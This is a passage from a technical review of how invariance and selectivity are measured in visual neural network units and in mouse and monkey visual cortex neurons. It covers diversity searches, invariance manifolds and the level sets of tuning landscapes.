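The second-level filters take the first level's outputs, which are never negative, as their input. If all the weights in a second-level filter were positive, the weighted sum would still have both properties in the proof, and the unit would again have zero selectivity. Negative weights change this, because subtracting one convex function from another doesn't generally give a convex function.

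Let a and b be two vertical Gabor patches a quarter of a cycle apart, and c and d two horizontal ones, all of length 1 and orthogonal to each other. Consider the unit

f(x) = max(0, √((a·x)² + (b·x)²) − √((c·x)² + (d·x)²)).

Each square root is an idealised first-level unit that responds to stripes of one orientation at any phase. The second level adds one and subtracts the other. The optimal stimulus is a vertical Gabor patch of any phase, as for the complex unit. If horizontal stripes fade in, the response is cos(δ) − sin(δ), the same as for the earlier unit with one suppressive filter. For a patch of 441 pixels, the unit gives these values:

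| Angle | Highest response | Cosine baseline | Average in random directions | Lowest response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1π | 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 0.2π | 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| 0.3π | 1 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0 |

Tsai and Cox measured something similar in two-level units. The average invariance curve stays high, and the selectivity curve drops well below both the baseline and the random walk. The example also shows why the selectivity paths no longer look like noise, since an image can lower the response quickly only if it contains the particular pattern that the unit subtracts.

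The proof also shows a limit on how well a one-level unit can distinguish similar images. Its response stays between cos(δ) and 1 times the peak, so its responses to two images at 0.1π from the optimal stimulus can differ by at most 5% of the peak. For the subtractive unit, they can differ by 36%. Tsai and Cox argue that selectivity helps recognition because, of two equally invariant networks, the one with the larger gap between its curves reacts more strongly to subtle differences between images.

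Random second-level filters almost certainly contain negative weights. Pinto and Cox draw the weights from a uniform distribution but don't give its range. If the range is centred on zero, even the smallest second-level filter in these networks, with 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 weights, would have all positive weights only once in about 5 × 10²¹ draws. If the range contained only positive numbers, the two-level units would have zero selectivity too, unless something else in the network made them selective.

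Normalisation between the levels is the obvious candidate, but Tsai and Cox did not test the two explanations separately. They could have done so by replacing every second-level weight with its absolute value and repeating the searches. Without normalisation, the selectivity should then disappear.

A trained network gives some indirect evidence that normalisation is the smaller factor. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) describes a network that learned from unlabelled images. Its best single unit detected faces with 81.7% accuracy, on a test set where always answering "no face" gives 64.8%. The best unit still reached 78.5% without the local contrast normalisation layers, but only 71% in a one-layer network, so most of the gain from depth remained without normalisation. The best linear filter reached 74%, more than the one-layer network's best unit,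 though it had the advantage of being chosen from 100,000 filters taken from the training images. All these figures are accuracies rather than selectivity scores.

### How far the comparison generalises

"Deep" here means two levels. The proof suggests that the step from one level to two is special because it first allows a network to subtract one rectified output from another, and a third level adds no similar ability. The large difference in selectivity is therefore no reason to expect further jumps in networks with twenty or a hundred layers. A trained one-level network with biases could also already have some selectivity.

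Besides depth, the two groups also differed in receptive field size, which was 441 pixels for two-level units and 121 for one-level units. This doesn't matter much for selectivity, since the proof works for a patch of any size, and a one-level unit with a field of 21 × 21 pixels would still score zero. But it could matter a great deal for complexity, capacity and accuracy, because a larger patch has room for more kinds of texture and more ways to deform them, and it shows more of the face. Separating the effects of depth and field size would require one-level networks with larger receptive fields, and Tsai and Cox report none.

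Training could change the two-level results in either direction, because it determines which patterns a second-level unit adds and subtracts, and so how steeply the response falls and along which path. The results with random weights show only that strong selectivity doesn't require learning. An elaborate selectivity path in a trained network is therefore not, by itself, evidence of something the network has learned.

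### Searching with a group of units

To explain why some two-level networks matched faces better than others, Tsai and Cox examined the 32 top units of each network together instead of single units. They chose 16 face patches at random as reference images. They used the group score described earlier, which rises as the 32 responses to an image approach those to the reference.

To measure a network's invertibility, a search starts from random images and tries to reproduce the network's 32 responses to a face patch, with no limit on how far the images can be from that patch. The invertibility score is the average similarity between the original patch and the images from ten runs, using a standard measure of structural similarity. If the network is highly invertible, images that produce the same responses as a face patch also look like that patch. The reconstructions were generally blurrier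 than the originals, but in good networks they were recognisably similar. Across the 100 two-level networks, the rank correlation between invertibility and accuracy was ρ = 0.64, the strongest of any single measure. Other measures of image similarity gave similar correlations.

The name "invertibility" is a slight overstatement. By the same count as for a single unit's level set, 32 responses can fix at most 32 of the 440 independent ways these images can vary. That leaves at least 408 ways to change an image, at least slightly, without changing any response. The score measures how face-like the images the search finds are, which depends on the search as well as the network.

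To measure alignment, Tsai and Cox keep the search at 0.1π from the reference face and look for the changes that affect the group's response least and most, with 20 runs for each. They then test whether these changes resemble the ways faces differ. They compute the principal components of the face images, the patterns that account for most of the variation among them, and describe each image found as a weighted sum of these patterns. A low total of the absolute weights counts as good alignment because it means that a few patterns are enough, regardless of which ones. Well-aligned changes looked like changes in lighting or facial structure, and badly aligned ones looked like noise.

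Accuracy was higher in networks with lower totals, both for the changes the group ignored (ρ = −0.44) and for those it reacted to most (ρ = −0.56). The better networks seem to tolerate some changes that occur in real faces and react to others. The networks with poor alignment mostly ignored one kind of noise and reacted to another, which is of little use for telling people apart.

A third measure, explanation power, is based on the optimal stimuli of single units. Tsai and Cox took 10,000 patches from the facial regions of the photographs and measured each patch's overlap with a unit's optimal stimulus by their inner product. They averaged the overlap over the top 100 patches for each unit, and then over the 32 units. The final average had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy.

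In the best networks, no single patch looked much like the optimal stimulus, but the average of the top 100 did. This resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because choosing patches for their overlap with a template pulls their average towards the template. With 10,000 patches of pure white noise, the average of the top 100 would have a correlation of about 0.79 with any template of 441 pixels. The poor resemblance in the network with the least explanation power is more informative. Face patches hardly vary in the direction of that network's optimal stimuli, so selecting among the patches has little effect.

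### How much of the accuracy the scores explain

Tsai and Cox report these correlations with accuracy for the 100 two-level networks. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the networks' ranking that the measure accounts for.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Share of variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invertibility | 0.64 | 41% |
| Explanation power | 0.60 | 36% |
| Selectivity alignment | −0.56 | 31% |
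| Invariance alignment | −0.44 | 19% |
| Capacity of the group | −0.39 | 15% |
| Invariance of the group | −0.31 | 10% |
| Selectivity of the group | −0.24 | 6% |
| All seven together | 0.84 | 71% |

The separate shares add up to 158%, so the measures overlap heavily, and the 71% cannot be divided among them.

Selectivity separates one-level from two-level units almost perfectly, but among two-level networks it predicts accuracy least well, and the correlation is negative. Tsai and Cox attribute the weak correlations for invariance and selectivity to all the two-level networks having plenty of both. A group's response to random changes explains more of the variation in accuracy (18%), which they think may reflect differences in sensitivity to noise. Good two-level networks differ from bad ones mostly in the kind of change they are invariant or selective to, which the height of a curve can't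 show.

The results for single-unit scores were similar. Tsai and Cox averaged complexity, invariance, selectivity and capacity over the 32 units of each network. Together, the four averages explained 34% of the variation (R² = 0.34). Adding them to the seven measures in the table raised the share explained only from 71% to 73%.

The group measures' improvement over the four averages may not come from using groups of units, because nearly all the group measures also start from faces, while the averages use no faces. Explanation power helps to separate these factors. It is computed from one unit at a time but uses face patches, and by itself it explains 36%, slightly more than the four averages combined. So the faces probably account for much of the improvement. Tsai and Cox similarly conclude that measures which ignore the task may not mean much, and point out that the ranking of such networks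 can change when the task changes from matching faces to recognising objects.

The formula explains 71% of the variation in accuracy among the same 100 networks used to calculate its weights. Reusing those networks doesn't inflate the figure much. Seven measures unrelated to accuracy would explain about 7% of the variation by chance, and the usual correction for this lowers 71% to 69%. A more serious limitation is that all the evidence comes from one family of networks, one task and 16 reference faces. A stricter test would use the formula, with its weights unchanged, to predict the accuracy of new networks on new images.

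The correlations also don't show that invertibility makes a network accurate. The two-level networks had between 8 and 64 filters in their first level. More filters might preserve more of the image, making a face easier both to reconstruct and to recognise. Invertibility and accuracy would then be correlated even if neither affected the other. Tsai and Cox suggest training networks to be more invertible and seeing whether their accuracy improves, which could settle the question.

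## Sets of different images that drive the same unit

To measure capacity, Tsai and Cox run the same search 20 times, and whether the results differ is left to chance. Cadena and colleagues instead search for several images at once, all of which must drive the unit strongly while being as unlike each other as possible.

### An objective that rewards difference

The search starts from a batch of white-noise images x₁, …, xₙ and uses gradient ascent to maximise

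Σ f(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term adds up the unit's responses. The second favours natural-looking images, because P(x) is the probability that a separate network trained on small photographs assigns to the image. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch. Every image has the same energy, set to half the average for natural patches because the patterns tend to fill only the middle of the patch.

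The third term uses the smallest distance because a high average distance doesn't guarantee that the images spread out. If three of six images sit at one phase on the complex unit's ring and three at the opposite phase, the average angle between two images is 108°, the same as for six evenly spaced phases. The smallest angle is 0° for the two clusters and 60° for the even spacing. Even spacing also has a higher average straight-line distance, so the stronger claim by Cadena and colleagues, that the average would favour the clusters, isn't true on a ring. It is true on a straight ridge with two ends, because the highest average puts half of the images at each end.

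The distance d between two images is the difference between the responses they produce in the layer just before the unit's own. Two images therefore count as different only if that layer responds to them differently.

The weight λ sets the trade-off between how strongly the images drive the unit and how much they vary. For each unit, λ is the largest of eleven values, from 0.02 to 20.48 in doubling steps, that keeps the average response above a threshold. The threshold is 80% of the maximum response for a simulated complex cell and 90% for units in trained networks. On the imperfect complex cell, where repeated random starts had failed, λ = 2 spread the images evenly over all phases.

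A threshold below 100% allows some variety even for a unit with no invariance. A linear unit still gives 90% of its peak response to any image 26° from its optimal stimulus. Six such images, moved from the optimal stimulus in directions as different as possible, are all about 39° apart. The variety in a set therefore means little until it is compared with the variety in a linear unit's set, just as an invariance curve has to be compared with the cosine baseline.

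The result also depends on whether the threshold applies to the average response or to each image. For the two-filter unit with its second filter at 85% strength, six evenly spaced phases give an average response of 93%, so the whole ring passes a 90% threshold on the average. If every image has to reach 90%, each must lie within 56° of one of the two peaks.

### Texture and shape units in VGG-19

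Cadena and colleagues applied the search to seven layers of VGG-19, from the second convolutional layer (conv1_2) to the eighth (conv3_4). In conv3_1, which has 256 units, the diversity term increased the smallest distance between images at least twofold, and up to 100-fold in some units, while the average response stayed above 90% of the maximum. The distance increased much less in every layer of a copy of the network with random weights, so Cadena and colleagues conclude that training produces the invariance.

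The random copy is the right comparison, but the 100-fold figure is easy to misread as a measure of how much change a unit tolerates. It compares each unit's result with the same search at λ = 0, so it measures how much variety that ordinary search missed. If the ordinary search produces almost identical images, their smallest distance is close to zero, and even a modest spread gives a huge ratio.

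The sets suggested two kinds of unit, which Cadena and colleagues call texture detectors and shape detectors. One texture detector in conv3_1 responds to a dark grid on a brighter background, wherever the lines fall and however the grid is rotated. A shape detector in the same layer responds to a circular shape of varying size and colour, as long as it stays in place in the lower half of the unit's receptive field.

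To measure phase invariance, they optimise one image, twice as wide as the unit's receptive field, to maximise the unit's average response to all field-sized crops of the image. They divide this average by the average response to the varied images. The ratio stays close to one for a texture detector, because any crop of the texture drives the unit, but drops substantially for a shape detector, because no large image can have the shape in the right place in every crop.

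Feature visualisations often maximise a whole channel, meaning all the copies of a unit across a large image. This has the same effect as maximising the unit's response to all the crops, so it can hide what a single unit requires. For example, one unit in conv3_1 responds to a circular pattern at the upper right with rays pointing to the lower left, but its optimised texture looks like a field of oriented edges.

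A second measure tests tolerance to small deformations. It averages each of the 15 pairs from a set of six images, restores the energy, and compares the unit's responses to the averages with its responses to the originals. Averaging usually ruins a texture, but it works for shapes whose edges can each shift a little. Suppose that a unit detects a corner by adding the responses of two complex cells, one for the vertical edge and one for the horizontal. Averaging two of its preferred corners shifts the phase of each edge, but neither cell is sensitive to phase. In the worst case short of complete cancellation, one edge disappears, and the response is still 71% of the peak if each cell responds in proportion to contrast.

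Cadena and colleagues say that a complex cell should score high on both measures, so a high score on one doesn't require a low score on the other. (Its score on the second would be somewhat lower if the six phases were evenly spaced, since three of the 15 pairs would cancel to grey.) In VGG-19, however, units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other, most clearly in the conv3 layers. Shift invariance was lower in the later layers than in the earlier ones.

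They then examined four early layers of ResNet-50, whose skip connections carry signals past some of its layers. ResNet-50 was trained on the same photographs as VGG-19 and classifies them about as accurately. At the same 90% threshold, its sets of images were less varied on average than VGG-19's. Hardly any unit had a texture whose crops looked like its preferred images, but averaged pairs of images still drove the units well. So these layers tolerate local deformations but have very little of VGG-19's phase invariance.

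The lower variety alone would be weak evidence, because the distances come from different layers of different networks. The crop test is stronger evidence because it doesn't use those distances. But comparing two networks can't establish which design choice is responsible, since ResNet-50 and VGG-19 differ in much more than skip connections.

### Several directions at once

An invariance path goes in one direction, and a set can show several. Let a unit compute

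f(x) = √((a·x)² + (b·x)² + (c·x)²),

where a, b and c are orthogonal images of length 1. Every mixture of the three with length 1 gives the maximum response. An invariance path that starts at a can run towards b, towards c or in between, and its five images may all lie on one great circle. A set of six can contain a, b, c and their negatives, all at least 90° apart, which makes all three patterns visible.

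In exchange, the set doesn't show how the response changes with distance. At a 90% threshold, a unit with two equal filters can produce the same ring of images as a unit whose second filter is 90% as strong as its first, although only the second unit's response falls, by a tenth, along the ring. The response may also drop between the members of a set, as it may between the five images on a path. A set has no counterpart to the selectivity path, so it can't reveal an unselective unit.

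### Varied images for neurons in the mouse

A recording session is too short for a search like this on many neurons. Researchers therefore fit a network to a neuron's recorded responses, run the search on the network and, ideally, show the resulting images to the same neuron. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) did this with thousands of V1 neurons in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*.

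On the first day, awake mice saw 5,100 photographs while a microscope recorded calcium signals, which rise when neurons fire. Overnight, the researchers trained four copies of a small convolutional network on the responses and used their average prediction. On photographs held back from training, the median correlation with the recorded responses was 0.71, after correction for noise. They then computed an optimal stimulus for each selected neuron and 20 "varied exciting inputs" around it, by minimising

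(1/20) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r̂, 0) − λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image i and r̂ the predicted response to the optimal stimulus. Above 85%, a stronger response earns nothing, so the search spends all remaining freedom on making the images different. The distance is in pixels, within the neuron's receptive field, and every image must reach 85%.

At this threshold, a linear unit could have 20 images, each about 45° from all the others. Ding and colleagues allow for this variety by scaling their diversity index so that an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. They also ran simulated, noisy cells of both kinds through the whole procedure. The mouse neurons formed a continuous range between the two kinds.

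In the next test, on 500 living neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the optimal stimulus, whereas the network had predicted 85%. In a smaller experiment with 20 repeats of each image, only 18% of the images gave a response significantly below the 85% level. That figure understates how many fell short, because the test often misses a moderate shortfall. Ding and colleagues' power analysis suggests that single images typically gave 64% to 73%. The network's predictions were somewhat too high, but the images clearly drove the neurons.

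They also showed the neurons several kinds of control image. The table gives the responses to these images relative to the responses to the varied images. Not all rows cover the same group of neurons.

| Images | Response relative to the varied images |
| --- | --- |
| Optimal stimulus changed in random directions | 55% |
| Natural patches similar to the optimal stimulus | 63% |
| Crops of one texture over the whole field | 31% |
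| Crops of a texture in one part, fixed pattern in the other | 86% |

In the first row, all the random changes were closer to the optimal stimulus than any of the varied images. If a neuron were linear, even with a rectifier or any other rising output function, its response would depend only on this distance, and the closer images would have driven it at least as strongly. So the varied images follow particular directions that the neurons tolerate, as an invariance path does when it lies above the random walk.

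The last two rows test what Ding and colleagues call bipartite invariance. In many neurons, one part of the receptive field requires a fixed pattern, while the other accepts almost any crop of a certain texture. They write such images as

x = m_V·T + m_F·x̂,

where T is a random crop of the texture, x̂ is the optimal stimulus, and the masks m_V and m_F select the variable and the fixed part. If m_V covers the whole field, this becomes the texture model from VGG-19, which worked badly here.

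Some of the advantage over the texture model arises simply because the bipartite images contain a piece of the optimal stimulus. Ding and colleagues found that the responses stayed strong after they excluded neurons whose images consisted mostly of the fixed part. They also tried a model with a different texture in each part and one that blended the texture and the fixed pattern over the whole field, but both matched the original sets less well. Blanking out the variable part of the optimal stimulus reduced the neurons' response to 33%, and blanking out the fixed part reduced it to 74%, so the variable part also contributes to the response.

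It is less certain how common the pattern is, because in nine of the 14 mice the researchers chose neurons for the live tests from those with unusually diverse image sets. They report that the findings also held in the other five mice, where they chose at random among reliable, well-predicted neurons.

They suggest that these neurons help to detect the borders of objects. In 77% of the neurons, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part, which would suit a border between a fine and a coarse texture. They also filled the outlines of photographed birds, and the backgrounds, with stripes. The best of these images contained a border for 99% of the model neurons, but about 75% would be expected by chance, because three of the four equally large groups of images had a border by design. They ran this experiment only in the fitted network.

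A further analysis used a dataset that maps the wiring between recorded mouse neurons. Neurons scored 0.16 higher on the diversity index than the neurons that send them signals, compared with 0.14 higher than nearby unconnected neurons (p = 0.04). Ding and colleagues take this as evidence of a hierarchy of invariance within one layer of cortex. The result needs replication because the difference is small and the analysis included only 19 sending neurons.

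### From separate images to a continuous family

A straight path between two images that drive the same unit can pass through images that don't. Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons* that two Gabor patches at opposite phases both drive a complex cell, but the image halfway between them is plain grey. Changing the phase gradually keeps the response high, and the full range of phases forms a ring. They therefore train a small network to produce the whole ring.

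This generator takes the coordinates of one pixel and an extra number z, and returns the brightness of that pixel. Running it over all pixels produces an image, and changing z changes the image smoothly. The values of z lie on a circle, so that z = 0 and z = 2π give the same image. Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, train it on 20 values of z at a time, spaced evenly around the circle and shifted slightly at every step so that no gaps remain. They maximise the average over these values of

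rᵢ/r̂ + λ log(Sₙₑₐᵣ/S_far).

S_near is high if image i resembles the images for the two nearest values of z on each side, and S_far is high if it resembles the other 15. Images must therefore change gradually with z, but those far apart on the circle must look very different. For neurons, training lowers λ whenever the response stops improving, and ends once the response averages 90% of the maximum across the images and is at least 85% for each.

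The second step compares neurons by freezing the generator for neuron A and searching for the shift, rotation, stretch and shear of the pixel coordinates that make A's images drive neuron B as strongly as possible. If B's average response is close to its maximum, B tolerates every change that A tolerates, apart from differences in position, size and orientation. The comparison is asymmetric. A simple cell's single Gabor patch can drive a complex cell fully, but the complex cell's whole family of images drives a rectified simple cell to an average of at most 1/π (32%) of its maximum, because most phases are wrong for it.

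Bashiri and colleagues compute this for every pair and group neurons whose families drive the others in similar ways. The method recovered all six types among 36 simulated neurons. They then applied it to the 100 best-predicted neurons out of 458 from V1 in two macaques. Two large clusters matched simple and complex cells. Three smaller clusters preferred more complicated patterns. One of these responded to checkerboard-like textures and tolerated local changes in them.

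This conflicts with the earlier result of Cadena and colleagues, who ran their diversity search on a network fitted to monkey V1. They found only simple and complex cells and concluded that V1 neurons probably have no other major invariances, but one search on one network is not strong evidence for that. The three new clusters are also uncertain. Bashiri and colleagues divided the clusters partly by looking at the images, did not show the images to the monkeys, and say that errors in separating the signals of neighbouring neurons could have produced some of the clusters.

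### How far the settings shape the result

In all of these searches, the researcher chooses which images are allowed and what counts as a difference between them. Someone could object that the resulting invariances come from those choices rather than from the unit.

The images in a set can depend on how the search measures the distance between them. If it measures distance in the previous layer, as in VGG-19, a shift that this layer ignores adds nothing to the set's diversity, so the search has no reason to include it. Pixel distance counts the same shift in full. Ding and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by replacing pixel distance with a distance based on the predicted responses of the whole population of neurons. They also changed the starting images, the network's random initialisation, its architecture and the search method, including a switch to a continuous generator. For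 97 neurons, the new sets resembled the original set for the same neuron far more than they resembled those for other neurons. This is good evidence that the sets don't depend on one particular setting.

The preference for natural-looking images has been tested less. Cadena and colleagues chose its weight α after inspecting the results of a trial run, then used that value throughout. The comparison with random weights doesn't rule out an effect of this preference, because it may suit trained units better than random ones. Ding and colleagues used no such term, although they smoothed each step of the search to suppress fine noise. They checked their results against 41 million patches from photographs. Only 0.006% of the patches reached 85% of the maximum predicted response, and only 37% of the neurons had more than 20 such patches. Those patches resembled the synthetic images but varied less.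 The neurons' tolerance therefore extends to natural images, but some of the variation in the synthetic images is rare in photographs.

A continuous generator also assumes a shape for the set of images it learns. Baroni and colleagues gave a complex cell's generator a line of z values instead of a circle. The two ends of the line count as far apart, so training pushed their images apart and the images did not form a closed ring. When they gave a generator one dimension for a cell that tolerates changes in both phase and orientation, it learned only part of the family. When they gave a generator two dimensions for a simple cell, which has no invariance, the images collapsed to a single Gabor patch, so the extra dimensions did not create a false invariance. Bashiri and colleagues always use one circle, so they could miss a second invariance in a neuron, but they are less likely to report one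 that does not exist.

They also repeated the macaque analysis from five random starts, which gave similar clusters, and fitted a second network of a different design. In the second network, the first network's image families drove the same neurons to 89% of the response produced by the second network's own families. The families are therefore unlikely to result from a quirk of one network. They could still reflect a fault in the recordings, because both networks learned from the same data. Only the mouse study tested its image sets on living neurons.

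Newer work deliberately varies which images are allowed. In *Beyond Pixels*, Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025) optimise the shape of a three-dimensional object so that a picture of it drives a model of a V4 neuron, and can then rotate the object or move the light. One model neuron tolerated moderate rotations but responded only to certain directions of light. These transformations are again chosen in advance, although they start from a shape fitted to the neuron. The objects drove the model neurons less strongly than images optimised pixel by pixel, probably because the objects have no surface texture. The researchers also picked neurons whose preferred images already looked like shapes. In *Neuronal Tuning Aligns Dynamically with Object- and Texture Manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) study the choice of allowed images itself, using the responses of neurons in three visual areas to steer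 image generators with different emphases.

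## Level sets around the peak in ResNet-50 and monkey visual cortex

Pixel searches would take too many images for a unit deep in a large network or a neuron late in the visual cortex. In *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, Wang and Ponce (2022) therefore searched only among images that one generator can produce. They also reversed the search, fixing the response and looking for the nearest and farthest images that produce it. In a trained ResNet-50, the response of late units fell off at a similar rate in every direction from the peak. This seems to conflict with the result for two-level networks, whose units combine wide tolerance with steep selectivity.

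### Searching over the codes of a generator

The generator is a network G that turns a code z, a list of 4,096 numbers, into a colour image. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox published it in 2016, and it is now usually called DeePSim. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* describes how G was trained both to reconstruct photographs from the activity they cause in a late layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and to make images that a second network could not distinguish from real ones. Codes that match no photograph still give images, so G can produce a huge variety of contours, colours and textures.

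To find a neuron's preferred image, an algorithm proposes codes, G turns them into images, and the algorithm uses the neuron's responses to choose the next codes. Carlos Ponce and colleagues introduced this method for the monkey visual cortex in 2019, calling it XDREAM and using a genetic algorithm. In *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*, Wang (2023) found that CMA-ES reached higher responses than the genetic algorithm in both simulations and monkeys.

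In each round of a recording session, the animal sees 40 new images for a tenth of a second each. A search takes about half an hour. The search raised the firing rate significantly in 79% of 91 sessions. The recorded sites fired at an average of 229 spikes per second for the best generated images, compared with 145 for the best photograph and 161 for the best Gabor patch in the sets that Wang tried.

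The codes also let an experimenter move away from a peak in small steps, because a small change in the code gives a small change in the generated image. Photographs alone don't allow this, since most photographs in a set of 50,000 have no close neighbour. Lengthening a code mostly raises the image's contrast, so searches that need a fixed contrast keep the length constant and change only the angle.

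### Fixing the response instead of the distance

For a chosen response c, Wang and Ponce look for the code that minimises

|f(G(z)) − c| + β·D(G(z), I*),

where I* is the image at the peak and D is a distance between images. The first term keeps the response near c. If β is positive, the search moves towards the nearest image with that response, and if β is negative, towards the farthest. Wang and Ponce used 5 and −5.

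The images that produce the same response c form a level set. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a level set normally has 4,095 dimensions, so a search can only sample it. Wang and Ponce summarise the samples around one peak by the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance from that peak.

This swaps the axes of the fitness-distance diagram. Tsai and Cox choose a distance and measure the gap between the highest and the lowest response. Wang and Ponce choose a response and measure how far apart the two curves cross it. The selectivity curve crosses it at the nearest image and the invariance curve at the farthest, as long as both curves fall steadily. The units from earlier sections would give these values at 80% of the peak response, with distance as the pixel angle and 90° as the limit:

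| Unit | Nearest image | Farthest image | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 37° | 37° | 1 |
| Two equal filters | 37° | 90° | 2.4 |
| Vertical stripes minus horizontal stripes | 11° | 90° | 8.5 |

The ratio avoids a defect of Tsai and Cox's scores, because squaring a linear unit's output or adding a threshold leaves the ratio at 1 for every response above zero. But the ratio merges tolerance and selectivity into one number, so a large value can come from a distant farthest image, a close nearest image, or both.

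The objective also only loosely constrains images to the chosen response. With β = −5, an extra 0.1 of distance offsets missing that response by 0.5. How closely the images stay on their level therefore depends on the scale of the unit's responses.

### Distance as people judge it

The distance D is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018. LPIPS compares the outputs that two images produce in several layers of a trained network. At each position, it scales each image's list of filter outputs to length 1, subtracts one list from the other and squares the differences. It then multiplies each squared difference by a weight for that filter, averages over positions and adds up the layers. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked more like an original.

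Identical images have a distance of zero. According to Wang, the average distance is 0.56 between two random photographs, 0.47 between two random images from the generator experiments, and 0.16 between two random Gabor patches.

Because LPIPS sums squared differences, doubling a change roughly quadruples the distance, at least near the peak. An LPIPS ratio of 4 corresponds to a ratio of only about 2 in an ordinary distance such as the pixel angle.

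### Peaks in a robust ResNet-50

For the network experiment, Wang and Ponce used a robust version of ResNet-50, one trained on deliberately perturbed images. They chose it because it ranked high at the time on Brain-Score, a comparison of networks with the visual system. They took 60 units from each of six layers and searched at 11 response levels. At each level they ran five kinds of search, 40 times each, which makes 792,000 searches:

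- from the peak, for the nearest image;
- from the peak, for the farthest image;
- from random codes, for the farthest image;
- from the peak and from random codes with β = 0, as two baselines.

Before comparing two images, they masked everything outside the unit's receptive field.

In the middle layers, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest was large, so some changes to the image lowered the response quickly while others of the same perceptual size hardly affected it. In the penultimate layer, the ratio averaged 1.77, with a standard deviation of 0.46 across the 60 units. Wang and Ponce conclude that the peak of a late-layer unit is nearly isotropic, meaning that the response falls at a similar rate in all directions. Near its peak, such a unit behaves like a radial basis function, which depends only on the distance from a stored pattern.

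"Isotropic" is a fair description of 1.77, especially as it corresponds to only about 1.3 in an ordinary distance, but the figure depends on both the unit and the distance measure. LPIPS is computed from the layers of a trained network, and a late unit in another trained network may well be insensitive to the same changes as LPIPS. If a change barely affects either the unit or LPIPS, the farthest image won't measure as far away.

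When distance is measured in the generator's code, no unit is isotropic. Wang computed the curvature around the peaks of five units in each of AlexNet's eight layers and found that it varied by four to nine orders of magnitude between directions. Much of this variation comes from the generator, because many directions in the code hardly change the image. The trend with depth still agrees with the ResNet-50 result. Only a few directions had much curvature in the first layer, but many did in the last three.

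The distance between random generator images also limits the ratio. If they are about half a unit apart, and the nearest image with a given response is already 0.3 from the peak, the ratio can't rise much above 2. Low response levels are therefore bound to look more isotropic than high ones in any layer.

### Whether random starts find separate peaks

In every layer that Wang and Ponce tested, searches for the farthest image got farther from the peak when they started from random codes than when they started from the peak itself. The ratio of the first distance to the second was 1.53 and 1.62 in two middle layers and larger in later ones. They infer that the level sets fall into separate pieces around separate peaks. They describe the peaks of middle units as fairly well connected by ridges and the peaks of late units as isolated.

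The inference depends on the explicit assumption that a gradient search can reach every point in a connected level set, which isn't generally true. Suppose a connected level set contains a route along which the distance from the peak rises to 0.4, dips to 0.3 and then rises to 0.5. A search from the peak that only increases the distance stops at 0.4. A random start may land beyond the dip and reach 0.5, and the result looks like two peaks. More searches from the same peak don't help much, since they all begin on the same side of the dip.

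Stopping early would also distort the other finding. The distance from the peak to the farthest image found is the denominator of the ratio for separate peaks and the numerator of the ratio for isotropy. If the search from the peak stops too soon, the peaks look more isolated and more isotropic than they are, the combination Wang and Ponce report for late units. Searches seem to get harder with depth. In CaffeNet, restricting the search for the best image to 50 random dimensions of the code reduced the responses of deep units by a much larger fraction than those of shallow ones. So part of both trends could come from the search. The curvatures in AlexNet avoid this problem because Wang computed them at the peak, without searching for a distant image. They support the trend towards isotropy but can't show whether the peaks are separate.

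Work on whole classifiers gives a further reason for caution, because it shows that a barrier on the straight line between two images is poor evidence that no low-loss route connects them. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) gradually blended one photograph into another that the classifier assigns to the same class. Over 5,000 pairs, the median peak loss was 1.79, which corresponds to a probability of only about 17% for the correct class. In their main example, two photographs of jackfruit, they adjusted the blend with the highest loss by a few per cent of the pixel range. A path with a single bend, through the adjusted image, then kept the loss below 0.001 apart from small bumps that they could remove in the same way.

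*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) presents an algorithm that starts from one image and moves towards another of a different class, taking only steps that leave the network's confidence in the first class almost unchanged. It reaches images that no person would put in that class, and the network's confidence stays at almost 1 along the straight line back to the starting image.

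Both studies let every pixel vary and measure the network's confidence in a class, whereas Wang and Ponce measure one unit's response, and only to generator images. If a path between two peaks runs through faint pixel patterns, the generator may not be able to produce the images along it, so the peaks can be separate among generator images but connected among all images. The classifier studies therefore don't refute the inference, but they make early stopping a serious alternative.

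A direct test would take two images that evoke the same response, the farthest one found from the peak and the farthest one found from a random code, and try to join them by a bent path of codes that keeps the response at that level. Finding such a path would show that both images are in the same connected level set. Not finding one would prove nothing by itself, but if the method worked for many middle units and hardly ever for late ones, that would be decent evidence that the late units have isolated peaks.

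Another check takes less compute and uses the lowest level. For a rectified unit, the images that produce zero response normally form a large region, which is most likely connected. If random starts still get farther at that level than the search from the peak, that search is stopping early.

### Ninety maps from the cortex

The monkey data come from *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022). Wang and Ponce recorded through electrodes implanted in V1, V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (IT), a later stage that responds to more complex patterns. After each search for a preferred image, they defined a hemisphere that passed through that image's code, using the three directions in which the codes had varied most during the search. They then showed the animal 101 different images from a grid of points spaced 18° apart on this hemisphere. The responses form a two-dimensional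 map with the preferred image near the centre.

On such a map, a level set is a contour line. It can be a closed loop, a line that runs off the edge, or several pieces. Wang and Ponce smoothed each of 90 maps, drew 21 contours at equal steps between the lowest and highest response, and counted the loops and lines at each level. They then moved down from the peak and recorded the lowest level at which the contour was still a single loop. A low value means the map has a single, bell-shaped peak over most of its height. If the value is high, the loop reaches the edge of the map or a second peak appears only a short way down.

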